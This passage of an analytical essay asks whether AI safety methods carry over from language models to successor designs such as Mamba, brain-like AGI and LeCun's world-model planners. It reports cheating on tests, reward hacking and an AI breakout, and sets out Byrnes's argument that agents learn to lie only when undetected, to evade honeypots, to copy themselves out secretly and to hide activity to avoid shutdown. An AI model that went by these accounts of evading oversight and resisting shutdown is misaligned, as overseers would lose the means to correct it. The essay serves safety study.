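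| Tool | Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Transformer, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the probability of a behaviour from steering | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Truth probe, difference-in-means method | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Anomaly detector, same method | 0.82 | 0.85 |

This result supports direct transfer. Even some of the failures were the same, as steering hardly affected flattery in either model. But the result is less surprising because the tuned lens needs a network in which each layer adds a correction to a running total, and Mamba and RWKV also have that structure. Paulo and colleagues did not try to trace circuits, the chains of components that carry out a particular computation.

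Finer tools have needed more work. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. The entries are normally lists of numbers, but several recent recurrent models update their memory with a grid of numbers, so an ordinary entry cannot replace an update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigns the dictionary so that its entries have the right shape. Young replaced what the model had just written to memory with the best-matching entry, then compared the model's final predictions with the originals. Replacing the update changed the predictions less than deleting it did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases, and in 88.1% of cases on a version of Mamba.

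Doing less damage than a deletion is a fairly weak test, and the main results come from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. When Young applied the same method to a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, the replacement did no better than chance. The attempt to steer the Mamba model's writing through its memory also failed.

Some people also expect tools to transfer because networks trained on data from the same world may arrive at similar internal concepts. Researchers could then translate a successor's activations into concepts they already know from language models, or even directly into English. The new evidence is mixed. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba and a transformer and scores them 0.78 for similar activations but only 0.23 for similar function. If that holds generally, a label that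 is accurate in one network could be misleading in the other, because similar activations may serve different functions.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found another difference when they ran 10 million tokens through a small Mamba and a small transformer. The transformer had separate features for different oddities of formatting, whereas Mamba packed unrelated oddities into what they call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to Mamba's limited memory. A shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain it, since Mamba was the larger model. The safety worry is that the same neuron might respond to both a rare, dangerous pattern and a misplaced comma, though two small models are thin evidence for that.

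Transformers keep changing too. Many current language models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this complicates the standard way of finding a circuit, in which researchers change one activation and see how the output changes. The change may also cause later layers to pick different experts, which makes it hard to tell which effect the researchers have measured. A layer that picks 8 experts out of 256 has about 400 trillion possible combinations.

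Barez and colleagues add that many methods judge what a model is doing by its next word, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a malicious request. A diffusion language model fills in words at many positions at once, so there may be no single next word to examine. For recurrent models, they list basic open questions, including how the models store information in memory and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

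The timing matters as much as the results. Mamba appeared in December 2023, and the study by Paulo and colleagues followed four months later. Young's redesigned autoencoder came more than two years after Mamba. Few people were working on the problem and nobody treated it as an emergency. A determined effort could be much faster, but Byrnes expects at most two years of warning.

All these models are also language models trained on the same kind of text, and Mamba and RWKV learn by predicting the next piece of text, as ordinary transformers do. A planner trained on video would be a much harder test, although researchers have built some monitors for JEPA models. Barez and colleagues offer one encouraging precedent. Circuit research began on a network that classified images, and the idea carried over to transformers, although researchers had to work out the details again.

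### Reading the model's written reasoning

If researchers applied language-model safety methods directly to a successor, the clearest loss would be *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. OpenAI made this monitoring one of its main remedies after the Hugging Face breach.

The method works partly because of how transformers compute. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next piece. For a longer calculation, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person does long division on paper. Hard tasks therefore tend to leave a written record of the steps. The record is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues treat checking it against the network's actual computation as a separate research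 problem.

A system that fed its activations straight back into itself would not need to write out its reasoning. A JEPA planner would work without written reasoning from the start, because it compares predicted futures as lists of numbers. But developers could also make a language model feed back its activations if that improved performance, so they could lose the ability to monitor written reasoning even if nothing replaces language models. A team that invests heavily in this monitoring is assuming both that language models will remain in use and that they will keep reasoning in text.

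Researchers might be able to adapt some language-model safety research to a successor. In resampling, for example, they stop a model partway through its reasoning and let it continue many times to see which sentence determined the outcome. They could similarly stop a planner's search at a half-finished plan and let it continue many times. This would show which step mattered, but not the reasoning behind it.

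The more ambitious replacement is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another network's activations. It might eventually give a planner something like a readable chain of thought. So far, according to Barez and colleagues, AI agents that investigate language models have not clearly done better with such tools than by only watching behaviour. An oracle's answers about a planner would also be harder to check than its answers about a language model, which researchers can at least compare with the text that produced the activations.

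### A method that did carry over

Safety research has transferred between very different kinds of AI before, in the opposite direction. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward function, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *R*, so that

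*P*(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the person's choices, while the agent learns to earn the predicted reward. The agent learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons. The method also worked on Atari games.

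Several years later, the same procedure became central to turning language models into chatbots, with people comparing written replies instead of clips. The formula stayed the same because it does not depend on what produced the things being compared. The method would presumably also work on a robot planner, since it started with simulated robots.

The method's weakness also carried over to language models. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Language models trained on people's preferences often learn to flatter. In both cases, the system learned behavior that won approval, and the people giving approval could not distinguish it from the behavior they wanted. The robot hand experiment could therefore have served as a useful warning about chatbots.

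This is still a single success, and people remember it because it succeeded. A fair test would count how many of the safety methods that researchers tried on game-playing agents in 2017 are in use today, but I know of no such count. The precedent also had a large capability externality, because learning from preferences made language models far more useful to customers and gave companies another reason to build bigger ones.

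### Help from trustworthy language models

Safety research on language models could transfer indirectly even if none of its tools fit the successor. Language models could write and run experiments on the successor, monitor it for suspicious actions, and help design it. Developers will probably use them for design whether or not safety researchers approve. A language model with bad goals could sabotage the safety work or shape the successor to share those goals, so aligning language models would be worthwhile even if they never became the most dangerous systems.

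Besides having no bad intentions, the models would have to work hard on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and admit when they had failed. The evidence from 2026 is not very reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, and the team that investigated the Hugging Face breach found its AI assistants often unreliable.

Greenblatt, who expects a successor to arrive gradually, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods for using AI to oversee stronger AI have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. A successor would add a difficulty. A language model that monitors another language model reads text much like its own, but for it to monitor a planner, someone would first have to turn the planner's actions into something it can judge.

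Byrnes welcomes help from language models but does not count on them as independent researchers, because he expects them to remain ordinary tools. He also objects more generally to handing alignment research to AIs, because an unaligned AI would at best be trying to impress people, and people have often been impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. He thinks help from the successor itself would come too late. By the time it could contribute to alignment research, he argues in *Foom & Doom 1*, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier than alignment research, because superintelligence would take only a little more assembly, while alignment would still need new concepts.

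He also sees no good time to do the work. If the method becomes widely known, other groups will rush to build the system and the warning time will shrink further. If the developers keep the method secret, outside researchers will have nothing to study.

The best reply is that language models could help rerun known experiments without being able to do research independently. Suppose the field has 200 experiments worth repeating, and adapting each one takes a person four weeks. A team of 20 would need 40 weeks. If language models cut each person's work to half a week per experiment, the team would need five weeks. It could then finish with only three months' warning, while with two years' warning it could finish even without the models' help.

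By Byrnes's estimates, the successor would be cheap to experiment on. At the $13,000 per training run worked out earlier, 200 separately trained copies would cost $2.6 million, and he expects training to take only a couple of weeks. The same low cost makes the successor hard to contain. If the first version costs $200 million to train, the team will have to share one trained system and fine-tune copies of it, but on Greenblatt's view it will also have more time.

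None of this works if a single training run goes straight from unimpressive to superintelligent, which Byrnes considers possible. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because unless the developers share access, their own staff would have to run all the experiments, and they might be the people least inclined to stop and do so.

Language models are also better suited to adapting some kinds of safety research than others. An auditing game has a known answer, so people can check whether a language model has adapted it properly, and language models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable results. By contrast, nobody knows what a brain-like AGI's reward function should contain, a plausible wrong proposal could easily pass for a right one, and there is no experiment on language models to repeat. If work on that question is necessary, people will have to do most of it before the system exists.

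## Brain-like AI: designing reward functions before the system exists

Since 2019 Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute, has been trying to explain how human social instincts work. He wants the explanation to help design a reward function for AGI. People sometimes care about one another without expecting anything in return, and whatever makes them do so could be a starting point for the reward function if someone builds an AGI with the brain's learning algorithms.

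His programme is the fullest example of successor-specific research. He has picked a design that nobody has built and used neuroscience to predict its main parts, and he is trying to work out the part most relevant to safety in advance.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. At birth it produces little of use, like a neural network with random weights, and it gets nearly all its content from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in detail. These circuits run innate reflexes and supply innate rewards, which is why pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good.

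Suppose a hungry woman thinks of walking to a bakery. On Byrnes's account, roughly the following happens.

1. Her cortex has built a world model by constantly predicting what she will see, hear and feel, and correcting its errors. It uses the model to imagine the walk and the bread.
2. Small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, predict how the steering subsystem will react to this thought. Byrnes calls them short-term predictors.
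3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as how hungry she is, and marks the thought as good or bad.
4. If the mark is good, she goes. If the bakery keeps turning out to be closed, the predictors adjust and the idea loses its appeal.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the code that takes the place of the steering subsystem. This code would be a tiny part of the program but have a very large effect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes points out that AlphaZero would become superb at losing if it were trained with +1 for losing and −1 for winning. If the reward were always zero, a program of this kind would act at random forever.

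Connecting the two systems is the hard part. The steering subsystem has simple sensory processing of its own, including the superior colliculus, a visual area that responds to faces and scuttling things. It has no concept of a colleague or an insult. The cortex learns such concepts, but as unlabelled patterns of activity that differ from one brain to the next, so the genome cannot specify which pattern should make a person feel ashamed. Cognitive scientists call this the *symbol grounding problem*.

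The short-term predictors are Byrnes's answer. When a spider runs past, an innate circuit sets off alarm, and a predictor learns which patterns in the cortex were active at the time. Later, the word "spider" or the thought of a certain corner of the basement is enough to set off the alarm.

### What neuroscientists dispute

The most contested claim is that the cortex learns from scratch. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which describes Byrnes's January 2026 revision of a long series of essays, lists researchers' positions on it. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, explicitly accepts the claim, and Byrnes expects Jeff Hawkins, who distinguishes an "old brain" from a new one, to mostly agree. Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and would probably reject the claim. Researchers who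 think evolution "pre-trained" the cortex, much as a developer pre-trains a language model, would probably reject it too.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this is largely a disagreement about what the term means. The brain does not run the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name. But psychologists used the term first, for animals' tendency to repeat actions that turned out well, and the brain plainly does learn in that way.

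In an Asterisk essay, a researcher who has studied the brain's training signals since 2016 gathers the evidence for Byrnes's theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had specified those regions in detail and left the cortex generic, but a cortex with few cell types could still contain innate wiring.

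Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. So at least one animal's brain computes a reward by comparing behaviour with something learned, which is the kind of reward Byrnes's account of compassion requires.

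If Pinker's side is right, evolution could have attached social instincts to innate concepts. Programmers would have no such concepts to work with, so the brain's solution would be less useful to them, though they would still need a reward function.

### What language models get from imitation

Today's chatbots mostly behave well, and many researchers conclude from this that alignment is manageable. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes agrees that the good behaviour is real evidence about language models, but he thinks it is almost no evidence about brain-like AGI, because the behaviour comes from imitation.

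Pre-training turns what a model observes directly into what it does, so seeing "a" as the next letter makes it more likely to write "a". People don't learn this way. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. People often copy each other, but on Byrnes's account they do so because innate social drives make fitting in rewarding. They copy people they admire and avoid copying people they despise.

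A brain-like AGI would learn about kindness from books and from watching people. By default, this knowledge would not give it a reason to be kind, just as learning about waterfalls would not give it a reason to act like one.

Byrnes estimates that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. With random weights, the model would produce the right proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training by imitation raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement. However, most of those 47 factors come from learning to write anything coherent. A user would probably care more about the later training, which raises the model's success rate from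 0.1% to 30%.

Byrnes accepts that the balance may shift. In his simplified picture, some of a pre-trained model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, a little is nice until betrayal is advantageous, and a lot is incoherent or rude. Training on human preferences removes the third kind but cannot distinguish between the first two. Reinforcement learning on tasks then favours whatever works, including cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests fits this prediction, although METR could easily see it, and Byrnes is worried about cheating that nobody sees.

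Brain-like AGI would start without any of the niceness that language models absorb from human text. He argues that a good upbringing would not replace it for long, because the system keeps learning. Programmers would control its early experience, but after years in the real world its habits would depend on its reward function and on what works there, much as adults who live far from their parents drop habits they were taught as children.

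### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

Suppose a programmer wants an honest agent and decides to subtract points whenever it lies. The code can only use a condition that the computer can check, so it has to subtract points whenever a detector, human or automatic, reports a lie. The programmer would write the same code to penalize the agent for getting caught.

Suppose each lie earns the agent 1 point, perhaps by pleasing a customer, and the agent loses 10 points if the lie is detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from lying is 1 − 10*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to 1%, and raising it to 1,000 lowers it to 0.1%. A lie that nobody can detect still earns the agent 1 point, however large the penalty. So the reward function favours the rule "don't lie if you might get caught" more consistently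 than "don't lie".

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a capable agent will learn the first rule. Existing programs learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He expects the habit to generalise from small evasions to large ones, so that an agent in a laboratory would come to like the idea of secretly copying itself to the internet, since a copy with money and computing power could help with nearly any goal. He compares the agent to a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and would sincerely like to go to outer space. It would be very hard to stop the child from wanting to go, even though he won't get there.

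An obvious countermeasure is the honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that lets developers catch and punish the agent. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they change what the agent wants. A prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts learns which opportunities were traps, but he still wants to leave. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead, he will go.

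One commenter objects that AI assistants could help with detection, and that they need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. The commenter also complains that Byrnes assumes the hostile AI has perfect abilities while the helpful ones have flaws. Byrnes has softened one step of his argument in response. The commenter also notes that developers reward actions over a limited period, so schemes that succeed only later should earn no reward. Byrnes answers that people plan much further ahead than any reward they have experienced, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan.

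CoinRun raises a further doubt, because its agents learned a simpler goal than the one their reward function specified. An agent that could very rarely get away with lying might likewise learn to be honest all the time, even though its reward function favours lying in those rare cases. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result, this can happen whenever being honest in those cases lowers average reward by less than the margin at which training stops. There is much less reason to hope for this in an agent that never stops learning and gets better at lying every year.

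### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Points in a video game are an example, and so are the reward models for training chatbots, since they score only the text. He thinks that all behaviorist reward functions lead to scheming, and that almost every reward function in the literature is behaviorist.

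Alternatively, the reward can depend partly on what the agent is thinking. AI researchers already use one reward of this kind, the *curiosity reward*, which an agent receives when it encounters something its world model failed to predict. To encourage honesty, the reward function might subtract points when the agent forms the intention to deceive, whether or not anyone would find out.

To do that, the code would have to recognise an intention to deceive among the agent's internal patterns. Byrnes does not expect engineers to find it by inspecting a finished system, which could have millions of learned entries that change as it runs. The brain's predictors partly avoid this problem because they learn alongside the cortex and can track its concepts as they change.

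A commenter points out that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" also describes an agent that learns to fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that curiosity, a reward based on thoughts, makes alignment harder. So looking inside the agent may be necessary but isn't sufficient, and researchers still need to find out which internal rewards resist this kind of gaming.

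Another commenter proposes that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its estimate of a plan's value, so that the agent avoids plans whose value is unclear until it has investigated them safely. This could discourage bizarre plans in unfamiliar situations. It would do less to prevent routine lies, because a reward function that mistakes a lie for the truth may also estimate that its uncertainty is low.

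Byrnes wants *reward function design* to become a research field of its own. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably give a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to maximising it. Existing ideas include curiosity, reward shaping (extra rewards for steps towards a goal) and inverse reinforcement learning, and he would like dozens more.

### How compassion might work

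*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes first published in 2024, tries to explain an example that works at least some of the time. Its hypothesis has four parts.

Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of moving by switching on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". Predictors then learn to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks of an absent person.

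The third ingredient is control over attention and learning. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a concert, the brainstem forces their attention onto the spider before the predictors learn anything, because otherwise the person might end up afraid of concerts.

The last ingredient is the newest and the most important to the explanation. Suppose a man notices that his colleague Zoe looks stressed. For a fraction of a second, the "thinking of a person" signal makes his brain stop attending to his own bodily feelings, so any feeling active in his cortex at that moment is one he associates with Zoe. Predictors that learned from his own stress respond to hers, and since the signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat their output as information about someone else. The predictors have to stop learning at such moments. Otherwise they would soon learn that Zoe's stress does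 not predict his own, and the effect would fade.

Byrnes builds a "compassion/spite circuit" from these parts. One can summarise it as

reward = importance × relationship × the other person's apparent pleasure,

where relationship is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. A friend's pain gives a negative reward, which a person feels as compassion. An enemy's pain gives a positive one, or schadenfreude. Importance reflects how much is at stake in dealing with that person, so the boss's mood affects people more than a neighbour's.

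He thinks the same circuit explains why people want admiration. The circuit responds most strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. People therefore learn above all to value others being pleased with them.

If this is right, it shows how a reward function can discourage cheating even when nobody would detect it. A man who considers cheating an absent friend pictures her distress and immediately feels bad, even if she could never find out. But the circuit also produces spite and status-seeking, and psychopaths show that human brains don't always produce compassion. Programmers would have to keep some parts of the circuit and discard others, without knowing whether the good parts work alone.

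### What exists in 2026 and how to test it

So far the programme has produced essays and diagrams. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) gave a few examples of how social instincts might work, to indicate what kind of algorithm to look for. The 2024 hypothesis was much more specific, and two follow-ups in November 2025 connected it to everyday experience. The third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026 with 26 pages and 21 figures, and its full title still includes the words "a sketch". Nobody has turned the hypothesis into a reward function that would make an AGI care about people, and Byrnes describes writing such code as an unsolved problem.

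His confidence falls as the hypothesis gets more specific. He considers the two-subsystem picture and the first two ingredients solid and feels "pretty good" about the other two. He calls the circuits, which a programmer would need most, speculative and oversimplified at best.

Several experiments could test the hypothesis. Neuroscientists could find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its outputs go, and examine each target as a candidate for the "thinking of a person" signal. Byrnes also wants a *connectome*, a complete wiring diagram of a brain, and thinks a mouse connectome is possible within years. According to the Asterisk essay, researchers could also compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, but the whole effort would probably require very large mapping projects and take more than a few years.

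Some tests would be much cheaper. The hypothesis implies that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. A psychologist could test this by measuring arousal from pupil size and comparing it with behaviour in a standard sharing game. Byrnes has not checked this prediction and considers it weak because other factors could hide the effect. Existing animal results are ambiguous. Rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the circuit, but Byrnes notes that they might just enjoy the sound of a happy squeak.

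AI researchers could begin without waiting for neuroscience. One commenter suggests small simulations in which an agent sometimes sees information it should not use, such as a coding agent that can see the tests its program has to pass. Researchers would try different thought-based rewards and record how soon the agent starts cheating. A reward that fails in these simulations would be hard to justify using in any other system. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because such a simple agent could not work out how its monitor operates.

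### Objections to betting on brain-like AGI

The successor may not be brain-like. Asterisk's essay acknowledges that if large language models turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes replies that AGI is a future technology and people should prepare for every plausible route, and that Sutton, Silver and LeCun are all working on systems in the same broad family. This answers the objection for only part of his work. His argument about undetected lies applies to any powerful agent that learns from outward rewards, including one from Ineffable or Oak Lab. His theory of compassion depends on the AI having something like short-term predictors, so it would be far less useful for a system without them.

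His case for expecting brain-like AGI relies partly on a comparison with learning to drive. A person needs minimal instruction and about a week of practice, he says, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters reply that the learner has already spent more than a dozen years moving about and watching traffic. They add that engineers have spent a century redesigning cars and roads to suit human drivers, after early motorists made mistakes that would be unacceptable in a self-driving car today. These are good objections, and they suggest that the comparison overstates the brain's advantage. Some advantage remains, though, because a self-driving car uses the same redesigned roads and can train on far more hours of driving than any teenager has seen. The objections bear on whether brain-like AGI will arrive first, but the problem of designing its reward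 function would be the same even if it learned more slowly.

A more practical worry is that designs made without a real system to test them on rarely work in practice. Developers routinely train language models with imperfect rewards, and the models do not plot to seize power. Byrnes answers that this kind of reinforcement learning is too weak to be dangerous. When a model exploits a flaw in the reward, it ends up writing "bean bean bean", and developers prevent that by limiting how far training can change the weights. He argues that the same limit would stop a brain-like AGI from learning anything impressive.

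He also explains why practical experience could mislead engineers. They train a learning agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. On his account, this would work and progress would look excellent until an agent became good enough at planning to treat being switched off as an obstacle and hide what it was doing.

That is a good reason to think ahead, but it doesn't make the resulting designs correct. Engineers could properly test a social instinct for machines only on a machine with a rich model of other people, and no suitable machine exists. Without such tests, work on the problem seems to me more dependable than work on the solution. The lie argument needs only a few assumptions about reinforcement learning, whereas the compassion circuit depends on a long chain of guesses about neurons. An AI version would add guesses about how the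 circuit behaves without a human body and childhood.

Many of these questions also arise for language models. A commenter on Byrnes's pitch notes that language-model researchers have no real field of reward function design either, and that they mostly study the effects of the few methods in use and seldom try different rewards. An essay from Redwood Research gives competing predictions of what reinforcement learning will make powerful AIs want, such as reward itself, a collection of habits suited to different contexts, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Byrnes says his own argument applies equally to future language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

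This raises the value of his programme if he is wrong about the successor. OpenAI attributed the July 2026 breakout partly to reward hacking, so a better theory of rewards would have been immediately useful. But this benefit applies to work on reward functions in general, and findings about the hypothalamus would be much harder to transfer.

### Can researchers study steering without speeding up learning?

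Research on brain-like AGI is an unusually clear example of safety research that could also advance capabilities, because building such an AGI requires the learning subsystem's algorithm, which nobody has. A neuroscientist who worked out exactly how the cortex learns could bring the dangerous system years closer. Byrnes's programme is supposed to help with safety much more than with capability by concentrating on the steering subsystem.

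The separation between reward and capability has some basis. Changing the sign of AlphaZero's reward makes it learn to lose instead of win, but does not make it any better at learning. Similarly, a compassion circuit would not help an AGI understand physics. A company in a hurry could leave the circuit out and still have a working system, which suggests that intelligence does not require it.

But the separation is incomplete. Three of the four ingredients in Byrnes's hypothesis concern how the learning subsystem operates: what the predictors learn, where attention goes, and when learning stops. A scientist testing the hypothesis would have to measure these, and someone copying the brain would also want to know them. A connectome would be worse in this respect because it would map both subsystems at once.

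Rewards can also make AI more capable. Asterisk's essay describes training signals as the least explored of the three main ingredients of modern AI, after architectures and learning rules. An animal cannot learn to survive from its own death, so animals evolved intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration, that let them acquire useful skills within a lifetime. Similarly, curiosity rewards helped AI agents beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game at which earlier methods had failed. By Byrnes's own account, these rewards improved capability and made alignment harder, and they are among the rewards his field would study.

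Research on the steering subsystem therefore includes both safer and riskier topics. Work on compassion is safer than work on curiosity, play and the timing of learning. But even a compassion circuit could speed up AI development indirectly by making the product good enough to sell, as learning from human preferences did.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit. Suppose the research raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points, and each extra year of preparation by everyone else is worth 4 points. If the research brings brain-like AGI forward by six months, that loses 2 points and leaves a gain of 3. Beyond 15 months, the research does more harm than good. It is hard to imagine one theorist's essays on compassion speeding up development that much, given how much published brain research developers can already draw on, but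 a publicly funded map of every connection in a human brain plausibly could.

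## Two successors proposed as safe by design: LeCun's planners and Bengio's Scientist AI

Byrnes is preparing for a kind of AI he expects other people to build, whereas Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are each trying to get a particular kind built, partly because they think its design would make it safe. They shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, and Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025.

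LeCun and Bengio disagree about how dangerous AI is. LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, as he explained in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

Both designs start with a world model. LeCun adds objectives and a search for the plan that best meets them, which makes the system an agent. Bengio leaves these out so that the system only answers questions.

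### How LeCun's planner chooses an action

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an agent made of separate modules, and his later talks keep the same basic design. Suppose such an agent controls a kitchen robot that has to carry a pan of hot soup to the table.

1. The encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers that represents the state of the kitchen.
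2. The predictor, which is the JEPA world model, takes this list and an imagined action, such as a step to the left, and outputs the list it expects for the next moment. The planner feeds each output back in to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions.
3. The cost module scores the predicted states for "discomfort". One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules as examples. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.
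4. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Two other modules play supporting roles. A short-term memory records past states and their costs, as VentureBeat explains, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, according to slides by LeCun (2023). The cost module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. It can then improve a plan step by step instead of guessing.

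The encoder and predictor learn together from recordings of observations and actions. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted list of numbers and the list the encoder produces for the next image. On its own, this rule allows a useless solution called *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every image the same numbers, so the prediction is always perfect. Much JEPA research has gone into preventing collapse.

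### A guardrail that changes the plan

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides from April, divides the costs into a task cost, which applies to the final predicted state, and guardrail costs, which apply to the states along the way. For a plan with predicted states *s*₁ to *s*ₕ, one can write this as

total cost = task cost(*s*ₕ) + the sum of guardrail cost(*s*ₜ) over all *t*.

In the kitchen, the task cost could measure how late the soup arrives. Suppose a child is sitting near the direct route, and the programmers add a guardrail to keep the robot at least one metre from people. The penalty is 50 points for each metre the robot falls short of that distance. Only one state on the direct route breaks the limit.

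| Plan | Closest predicted distance to the child | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 0.4 m | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Go around the table | 1.1 m | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait by the stove | 2 m | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Adding the guardrail makes the robot go around the table instead of walking straight across, without any retraining or examples of careful walking.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. At 8 points per metre, the direct route would total 8.8 points and the robot would still walk past the child. The programmers could instead forbid every plan that breaks the limit, but then the robot would have no permitted plan if the child ran up to it.

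### Safe "by design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun claims that such a system obeys its guardrails because of how it works, whereas a language model obeys only as far as its training has made it likely to. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." He made the same contrast with language models in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

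In 2026 LeCun has put more emphasis on prediction. His April slides describe agents based on language models as mapping a situation directly to an action, with no way to predict the effect. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that choosing actions without predicting their consequences is a bad method and that "it might be dangerous".

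This argument has some merit. The actor can choose only through the cost calculation, so no wording can make it skip the guardrail, whereas a clever prompt can sometimes bypass a language model's safety training. An engineer can also read the guardrail, change a number and see a different plan a second later.

LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of *model-predictive control*, in which the system plans several steps, carries out the first few and then plans again from what it sees. That would remove much of the pressure that leads to reward hacking. He would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan does not have the predicted result. The critic could therefore still learn to value the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agents' critic did.

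### How far the systems have got

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, presents a small working version of the encoder, predictor and search. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. To prevent collapse, the training objective includes a second term that pushes the encoder's outputs towards a bell-shaped distribution, which they cannot have if they are all the same.

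The system receives an image of the goal, such as a block in a certain position. It tries random sequences of actions in its world model, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with a world model that relies on a large pre-trained image encoder.

Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat both rival JEPA planners at pushing a block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. It did slightly worse than one of them at moving a cube in 3D, and worse than both at the easiest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that planning works only over short periods, because errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions.

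The planner in LeWorldModel minimizes only the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. Its objective has no guardrail term, so the results are evidence that the planner can plan, but they don't test the safety claim. An easy first test would be to add a forbidden zone to the block-pushing task and count how often the planner enters it.

V-JEPA 2, a bigger system, learned from a million hours of video, and LeCun's slides present a version that plans robot movements. AMI Labs intends to apply world models to industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, according to Observer. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it.

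### When the prediction is wrong

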